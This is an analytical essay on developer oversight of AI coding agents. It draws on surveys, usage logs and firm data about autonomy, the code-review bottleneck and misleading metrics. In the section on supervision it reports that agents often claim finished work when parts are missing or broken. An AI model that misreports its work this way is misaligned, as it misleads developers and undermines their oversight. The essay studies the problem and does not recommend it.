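A developer's tendency is how far their ratings generally fall above or below average, and an activity's tendency is how far the ratings for that activity do. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Who is using the agent therefore predicts how much autonomy it gets much better than whether it is writing tests or planning a feature.

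The remaining 70.3% also matters because developers' opposing preferences can cancel out in the average. If one developer trusts agents with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, the activity matters a great deal to both of them but makes little difference on average. The 2.1% therefore shows that developers don't agree on which activities deserve more autonomy, not that each of them treats every activity alike. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which would make it harder to vary them by task.

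### The autonomy developers say they would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied what developers at Microsoft would accept, which may differ from what they grant. They asked where people wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models then used fixed rules to sort 1,535 written answers from 448 developers into five levels:

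1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto it.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

The models labeled each answer with the highest level the person would tolerate. That level was 3 or below in 74% of answers, 4 in 10%, and 5 in 16%. Two researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed closely with the models, though a few sentences of free text can leave a lot open to interpretation.

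The median was level 3 for development, testing and infrastructure work, but level 2 for design and planning and for what the researchers call meta-work, such as mentoring, communication and learning. One developer wrote that mentoring is "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology".

Wu and colleagues' respondents seem to grant agents more autonomy than the Microsoft developers said they would accept, but the two surveys' scales don't match. Even for planning, 34% of Wu and colleagues' respondents chose one of the top two ratings, whereas only 26% of the Microsoft answers across all types of work went beyond level 3. A developer who lets an agent run any command and then reads every line before merging might rate its autonomy as 4 on Wu and colleagues' scale. On the Microsoft scale, she would be at level 3 for the code, because nothing takes effect until she approves it, and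 at level 4 or 5 for the commands.

The Microsoft answers are also older than their publication date suggests. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a companion paper, dates the survey to July 2025, more than a year before Wu and colleagues collected theirs. Agents improved greatly in between, so some of the same developers would presumably accept more now, especially since Choudhuri and colleagues found that people with more AI experience already accepted more.

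Both studies found that the developer matters more than the task. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, all the factors they measured, including the type of work, together explained about 7% of the variation in the level developers accepted. Other lasting differences between developers explained another 42%.

Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do it, even subject to their approval. Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to make their approval optional, while those who found the task more demanding were more willing. One developer who loved coding would hand it over anyway because there was "simply too much work to do".

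These effects are modest. For a developer with a 26% chance of accepting optional approval, a task one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more demanding would raise that chance to about 30%. Identifying with the task one standard deviation more strongly would lower it to about 22%. Still, the effect of demanding work is a reason to expect less oversight when people are busiest.

### Less work, but demanding supervision

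In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% found coding more enjoyable. However, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Supervising agents can take less time than writing the code and still be more tiring per hour.

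Forty-one percent of respondents often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts were missing or broken, so they had to check the work even when the agent sounded sure.

Most respondents (69%) said line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produced. Half said they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it when a rewrite would be too slow, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. Developers can therefore review every change and still merge code they couldn't explain.

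When the researchers asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, 66% of answers mentioned reliability. But 59% mentioned something reliability alone wouldn't provide, such as a record of what the agent did, limits on what it can access or a way to undo its changes.

### What happens to review when a firm adopts agents

Company records can show whether these complaints about review reflect real delays. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, the engineering analytics company whose Claude Code logs appeared earlier. The paper's August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program.

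Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents with similar firms that hadn't adopted them yet, because an adopter's output might have grown anyway. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and its engineers go from 100 pull requests a week to 130 by June, while a similar firm that hasn't adopted yet goes from 100 to 107. The second firm's increase estimates how much the first would have grown without agents, so the effect of adoption is about 23 pull requests a week. The study combines many such comparisons.

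This method works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have grown at similar rates. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopted agents depended largely on how long it spent on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which had little to do with its growth. That is plausible, although a firm that adopts agents quickly might also be changing how it works in other ways. The results cover whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, so they understate the effect on regular users.

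After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as people type, had much smaller effects, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

Finished work increased less than code did. Chen and Stratton count the Jira tasks and larger projects that firms completed. A completed task normally means the code has gone into use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could have been due to chance, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tasks didn't seem to have become larger, so a change in task size probably wasn't hiding a bigger gain.

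Code review explains much of the gap. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

They updated the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a software developer's commentary, gives the new figures:

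| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed Jira tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

If a colleague used to approve a change like the login page 20 hours after the developer submitted it, approval would now take about 31 hours. Larger pull requests can't be the main reason for the increase. The number of lines of code rose only slightly more than the number of pull requests, so the average pull request grew by about 6%.

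The increase in completed tasks is larger than the highest plausible increase given in the August version. Firms may have become better at turning agents' code into finished software over the spring and summer, or the estimate may depend on which firms and months the data include. In both versions, finished work rose much less than the amount of code.

Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without real review, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. According to the estimates, firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour down 22.7% and review labour up 43.4%. An engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and five reviewing would now spend about 15.5 hours coding and seven reviewing. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

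The longer review times are weaker evidence of careful reading than they seem, because reviewers and authors probably spend much of the extra time waiting for each other. Woodruff reports that the active part of a review, after someone has started on it, takes 58.5% longer. If people were working for all of that time, 35.7% more pull requests would more than double the total review work, but the estimated increase in review labour is only 43.4%. The rise in comments is better evidence that reviewers are finding more to object to. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on failures in live systems.

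### What an authorship percentage hides

The share of code written by AI would not measure this bottleneck. If agents wrote 80% of a firm's merged lines, the figure would be 80% whether reviewers approved each change within an hour or after a week. Changes still awaiting review don't count toward merged code.

Another study found an even larger gap between code written and software released. Three economists at MIT and Wharton studied 100,000 developers who used successive AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. According to Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), a Chinese article on the paper, agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, were associated with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and only 20% more software releases. These figures include the effect of the code completion tools that developers had adopted earlier. They describe people who adopted the tools rather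 than whole firms, which is one reason the increase in lines is much larger than Chen and Stratton's.

The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, such as review and release. This is lower than any value in Kwa's calculations, and means that more code is a very poor replacement for more human work. A simple version of such a model, which gives code and human work equal weight, is:

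output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This example gives code and human work equal weight, which the economists' estimates need not do, but it shows how an eightfold increase in code could lead to only 20% more releases.

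Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that the bottlenecks were now verification, code review and security, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

### Agents that review agents' code

One way to relieve the bottleneck is to have agents do some of the review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in showing that review is overloaded and that agents shouldn't be left to check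 their own work.

In the same survey, however, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many organisations must therefore use both AI and human review, with an agent looking for problems and a person making the final decision. This fits Chen and Stratton's updated data, in which, Woodruff reports, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools but people still did most of the reviewing. Wu and colleagues found that only 12% of their respondents relied on another AI tool to review agents' code, but they asked about developers' own practices rather than their organisations'.

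Manual review can also be fairly shallow. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said reviewers understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

CodeRabbit has gone further than most of the organisations in its survey. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer has been shipping risky work without asking for a review, it sends their changes to a human reviewer. This approach replaces some of the review with the risk judgement of the engineer who requested the change. In the survey, 48% of respondents would hold the requester accountable for how a change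 behaves if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, compared with 14% who would choose the person who approved it.

Public records show less human review than the surveys do. Amplifying, the tracker of coding agents mentioned earlier, examined 268 pull requests by various agents that people merged in July and August 2026. The projects all belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Amplifying found a human reviewer for 45.5% of the pull requests, compared with 77.8% for Cursor's agent alone. The sample is small and, like the earlier one, misses informal reviews. Open-source projects often have nobody whose job includes reviewing changes, so the rate at companies is probably higher.

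## Why the measures give different pictures

Most company claims and most field studies are based on different measures, so both can accurately describe the same developer.

### An invented week

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer works a 40-hour week and starts 200 turns with a coding agent. Of these, 196 last one minute, three last 20 minutes, and one runs overnight for seven hours. She merges 5,000 lines of code, of which the agent wrote 4,500. She spends 15 hours planning the work and reviewing the results.

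| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of code | 4,500 / 5,000 lines | 90% |
| Median turn | Middle of 200 turns | 1 minute |
| Average turn | 676 minutes / 200 turns | 3.4 minutes |
| Longest run | The overnight turn | 7 hours |
| Overnight run as a share of turns | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |
| Overnight run as a share of agent running time | 420 / 676 minutes | 62% |
| Planning and review as a share of her working time | 15 / 40 hours | 38% |

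Her employer could accurately announce that AI writes 90% of its code and that its agents work alone for seven hours. Someone with her product logs could report, also accurately, that a typical turn lasts a minute. A researcher who watched her for 45 minutes of the working day would see about four turns begin, but would miss the overnight run and have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the 20-minute turns. The researcher would probably see short turns with a lot of planning and reading in between, and correctly describe a developer who keeps her agent under close control.

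### Text, time, permission and decisions

The best-supported explanation is that the metrics measure different things. The AI share measures text, turn length measures time, auto-approve rates measure permissions, and Anthropic's study of planning and execution measures decisions.

Baumann and colleagues measured both who wrote the code and how users steered the agent in the same sessions. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In 25%, people wrote all of it, and in the rest the two shared the work. Yet Claude Code users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in all three groups. The agent's share of the code therefore barely predicts how often its user objected. A model labelled the pushback and made mistakes, but those mistakes could hide a large difference between the groups only if they happened to offset it.

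People also typed more prompt text per committed line when the agent wrote nearly all the code. The most common type of user in those sessions was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but repeatedly corrects the details.

Both pictures also come from within a single company. In its 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic wrote that using Claude generally involved "active supervision and validation", especially in high-stakes work. At about the same time, its chief executive was saying that Claude wrote most of the company's code.

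Even studies that measure the same thing can use scales that don't match. Wu and colleagues first tried to measure autonomy with the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, from operator to observer. Pilot testers found the roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 on that scale doesn't necessarily correspond to approver, the fourth role.

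### Records, medians and totals

Product logs also show directly that the choice between a median, a total and a record matters. *TraceLab* contains the daily Claude Code and Codex use of 43 developers, most of it presumably at the universities where its makers work. Their median turn lasted 38 seconds, the average was 4.3 minutes and the 90th percentile was 6.4 minutes. These three figures put limits on where the agents' time went. For every 100 turns:

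- All 100 turns together took 430 minutes.
- The shortest 50 took at most 38 seconds each, or 32 minutes in total, which is 7% of the time.
- The next 40 took at most 6.4 minutes each, or 256 minutes in total.
- The longest ten therefore took at least 142 minutes, or a third of the time.

The median turn length describes the usual experience of using an agent. It is of very little use for showing which turns take up most of the agent's working time, because the shorter half of all turns adds little to the total.

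But running time doesn't measure how much work an agent does. In *TraceLab*, tools such as test suites and shell commands took up about 60% of the running time, and single tool calls longer than a minute accounted for roughly half of it. For Claude, this time includes any wait for the user to answer a question or approve a command.

### People and tasks

Company figures come from unusual developers. Redwood Research points out that employees of an AI company may use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it well and to test their own product. This raises the AI share without necessarily making anyone faster.

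The tasks also differ. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 12 people found agents suitable for prototypes or small projects, and nobody found them unsuitable. Only 3 found them suitable for integrating new code with existing or old code, while 17 found them unsuitable. These answers date from 2025 and agents have improved since, but they suggest one reason why a browser built from scratch makes a better demonstration than a change to a bank's payment system.

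Vendors' logs also include many people who would not qualify for the observation studies, which required at least three years of experience, mostly in professional development. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of the 400,000 sessions it analysed in June. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were in management, sales and law. A lawyer who has the agent write a script to flag missing clauses in contracts appears in the same averages as a software engineer. If the lawyer can't read code, they can only steer the agent by saying what the script should do and checking what it finds.

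These studies show that the people and the tasks differ, but how much this affects the results is an inference. Wu and colleagues found that who the developer was predicted autonomy far better than the type of activity did, so recruiting different people could change a study's results a great deal. Measuring the effect would require giving the same tasks to staff at an AI company and to developers elsewhere.

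### Dates and models

Some results also go out of date within months, so studies done at different times can report different findings. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% by late summer, while the rate at which people interrupted Claude Code stayed stable.

It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to better models. Between the April and September releases of the dataset, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44% to 59%. But the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the improvement could come from better models, different agents or less demanding users.

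People in the older studies had already noticed some of the change. In 2025, one of Huang and colleagues' respondents said that a few months earlier they had needed to break tasks into quite small pieces, but that the new models were surprisingly good at larger ones. The median number of steps per prompt, which the same study measured at 1.8, may have been rising while the research was under way.

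Old models can't be the whole explanation, though, because people still wanted agents to consult them in August and September 2026. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. People who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task were especially likely to want that pause. A better model would misunderstand less often, but someone would still have to clarify an instruction that has two meanings.

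### Steering that logs don't record

Anthropic found in its usage logs that experienced users steer agents differently, approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often. The claim that steering has moved into planning and review is an inference from comparing these logs with interviews, observations and surveys of other people. None of these studies followed the same developers over time to record what they did instead once they stopped approving individual actions.

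The logs contain long gaps in which developers could do such work. In *TraceLab*, 92.3% of the time between the start and end of sessions fell between the agent's last activity and the person's next message. *TraceLab* calls this "human thinking", but some sessions stayed open for days, so much of it must have been sleep, meetings and other projects. With each gap capped at one hour, the gaps still made up 64.3% of the time, an average of 1.2 hours per session compared with about 40 minutes of agent activity. In the invented week, the 15 hours of planning and review would either fall within gaps like these or, if the developer worked on paper or with a colleague, not appear in the logs at all.

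Logs can also hide corrections that people type during a turn, as in the login-page example. *TraceLab* counts the model's next action as triggered by a tool, even though the model was partly responding to the correction.

### Selection and interest

Companies that sell coding agents decide which of their figures to publish. Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's chief executive had an incentive to imply that his prediction about AI-written code had come true and that progress was fast. It trusts specific figures in formal documents much more than remarks in interviews, because formal documents go through more checks before publication. This is a sensible rule for all the companies. Anthropic's later figure for merged code, which came with an explanation of what it counted, deserves more weight than a round number on a podcast.

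Commercial interest doesn't determine everything companies publish. Anthropic could have published only its longest, most impressive turns, but it also reported a median of about 45 seconds. It called turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model, or several agents sharing the work, would finish the same job in a shorter turn.

Researchers also select what they observe. Park and colleagues' 40-minute sessions would have captured little of the work of someone who writes specifications in the afternoon and leaves agents running overnight. Huang and colleagues' survey had the opposite bias because it favoured AI enthusiasts, which should have raised the amount of delegation they found.

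Academic publication adds a delay, about ten months for Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews. At the doubling rate METR estimated in November, the length of tasks that models can complete grows almost sevenfold in that time. Researchers also benefit from a memorable conclusion. "Professional software developers don't vibe, they control" will attract more readers than the finding that nine of 13 people reviewed every change.

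The recruitment rules and the dates are documented, but their effect on the results is an inference, as is the effect of the companies' commercial interests.

### The case that field studies understate autonomy

The best argument against the field studies is that the observed sessions were too short to include a long unattended run, so the studies leave out the work people delegate most fully.

Larger studies have a similar gap and can give a reliable median while missing most of the unattended work. Anthropic left non-interactive jobs out of its analysis of 400,000 sessions. If the overnight run in the invented week were such a job, logs of interactive use would contain 199 turns instead of 200, and the median would still be one minute. But the logs would be missing 62% of the agent's running time, and the longest turn in them would be 20 minutes.

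The field studies include interviews and surveys as well as direct observation. These asked people about their work in general, and people still described planning, correcting and reviewing. Even for an overnight run, someone has to decide what the agent should do, and usually someone reads at least part of the result. Running time also exaggerates the importance of these runs, since the longest turns in Jellyfish's data produced at most about 2% of commits.

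This reply works for the claim that developers decide what to build, but the field studies still almost certainly underestimate the amount of unattended activity. They also contain too few background jobs to rule out that many such jobs finish without anyone making a decision after the request.

### The case that company figures overstate it

The first argument against the company figures is that the extra code may be worth less than ordinary code. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa considers the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times faster at low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, although such code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Kwa also allows that researchers may produce some code because it's fun.

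Suppose 3,000 of the agent's 4,500 lines in the invented week were of this kind, each worth a tenth as much as an ordinary line. The agent's contribution would then equal 1,800 ordinary lines (300 + 1,500), and the developer's 500 lines would bring the total to 2,300. The AI share would fall from 90% to 78%, while total output would fall by more than half. Low-value code therefore weakens claims about productivity much more than claims about authorship.

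Code quality may differ too. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The people and projects in the two groups may also have differed, so the agents may not account for the whole gap. Still, a count of merged lines includes all of the agent's code on the day of the merge and leaves out the later work of finding and fixing these problems.

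Companies quote their most enthusiastic engineers and announce their longest runs, which makes the case for agent autonomy look stronger. Redwood Research also estimated that AI wrote much less of Anthropic's merged code than the 90% that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested.

Defenders of the companies can argue that the authorship claims have held up well. Anthropic's later, more carefully defined figure for merged code is still above 80%. Independent data also support the claims, since the agent now writes nearly all the committed code in over half of the sessions that open-source developers share. People discard a lot of what agents write, but a count of merged lines already excludes the discarded code. Because use is growing quickly, a figure that was too high when an executive gave it may be too low a year later.

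The companies have the stronger case about how much code agents write, at least for recent figures with a stated counting rule. People overstate that case when they use the share of lines written by agents, or the length of one run, as evidence that agents work without direction. Company executives sometimes encourage that reading, but the figures can't support it.

### The disagreement that remains

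Much of the disagreement disappears once everyone uses the same definitions. AI writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Typical turns are short, though a few are very long, and in ordinary interactive sessions people make most of the decisions about what to build. It is still unclear how much useful work agents do without a human decision between the request and the result, and how fast that amount is growing.

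The share of work that looks fully delegated depends on what counts as a request. Nobody makes a decision in the middle of a one-minute turn that adds a missing comma, so counting by turns would make nearly all work look fully delegated. A better unit is a whole task, such as building a login page, from the first request until the code is ready for final review. The task counts as fully delegated if the developer only read the finished page and merged it, but not if she had to send a second message about how the page should behave.

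The fairest measure of useful work is probably the time a skilled person would need to do it. Suppose the overnight run in the invented week moved old tests to a new testing tool and produced 900 of the merged lines. The developer spent two hours writing the instructions and one hour reviewing the result. A skilled person would have needed 10 hours for this task and 50 hours for everything the developer merged that week. If she steered all the other tasks, agents did 20% of the week's useful work without her making a decision along the way. The same run accounted for 0.5% of the turns, 18% of the merged lines and 62% of the running time. If she had thrown the result away, it would have contributed no useful work but still taken up 62% of the running time.

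Existing results don't give this percentage for any large group of developers. The closest result is from August 2025, when more than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. They were estimating from memory, and the result is now very old. The percentage can't be worked out from rates of pushback either. If people push back on half of all prompts, the corrections might be concentrated in a few difficult tasks or spread across nearly every task.

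The amount of work that agents do on their own is almost certainly growing. People are sending agents much larger requests than they did a year ago, and agents complete much longer tasks in tests. How fast it is growing is unknown, because a larger request can also lead to more decisions along the way.

### A study that would measure it

To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same developers through whole tasks and combine the logs with observation. A reasonable study might include 200 developers for eight weeks, drawn from AI companies, ordinary firms and open-source projects. The researchers should choose participants at random from all the agent users at each firm instead of asking for volunteers. If each developer started 200 turns a week, the study would record 320,000 turns, including about 320 above the 99.9th percentile.

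The logs would have to cover every agent the developers used, including background and scheduled jobs. They would also have to separate messages written by people from those generated by software, as *TraceDance* did. Some of this material already exists for public projects. *AgentLogs* could collect Copilot's background sessions without asking developers to install anything, because GitHub publicly displays the request, the agent's actions and the outcome.

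Next, the researchers would connect each session to the code that people merged. Baumann and colleagues do this by replaying the agent's edits in order, marking each line as old or agent-written, and comparing the result with the commit. But sessions and commits often overlap, and this method clearly matched only 47.7% of sessions. The researchers could avoid most of this problem by giving each task a number at the start and attaching it to every session, commit and pull request. They should also count abandoned tasks. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if users discarded everything in a fifth of all sessions, and those sessions scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

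Two recent experiments show how to record attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) logged how long each wait lasted and whether the person stayed on the agent's browser tab. A record like this could run for all eight weeks, although an open tab doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) collected much more detail. It tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses, recorded their screens, keystrokes and cursor movements, and matched all of this to the agent's log. Few people would accept that for two months, but more might agree to it for a few randomly chosen days, including mornings after an overnight run.

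The researchers could turn the recordings into hours using the 14 activities from Qiao and colleagues' golf study. Two researchers in that study independently coded a fifth of the video and reached an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scheme would need extra categories for planning away from the computer and for reviews by colleagues.

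Decisions are the hardest part to record, because people make some of them in meetings or away from work. At the end of each task, the developer could spend five minutes listing the choices that mattered, who made them and when. Other people would then make the same list from the transcript, and the researchers would report how often the two lists agreed. Review time should include the time of everyone who read the code, from the agent's first result to the merge. Three months later, the researchers would check whether the code was still in use and how much of it people had to repair.

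Being in the study would probably make some developers more careful. The researchers could estimate this effect by comparing each developer's logs from days with cameras to their logs from other days. They should also publish their definitions before collecting data, so that neither they nor the companies supplying the logs could pick the most striking measure afterwards.

One round would show how much fully delegated work there is. Measuring its growth would take a second round, perhaps six months later, with the same definitions and as many of the same people as possible. The researchers would need to report returning participants separately from new ones. Otherwise, many beginners joining could hide the growth, as may have happened with the flat median in Anthropic's logs.
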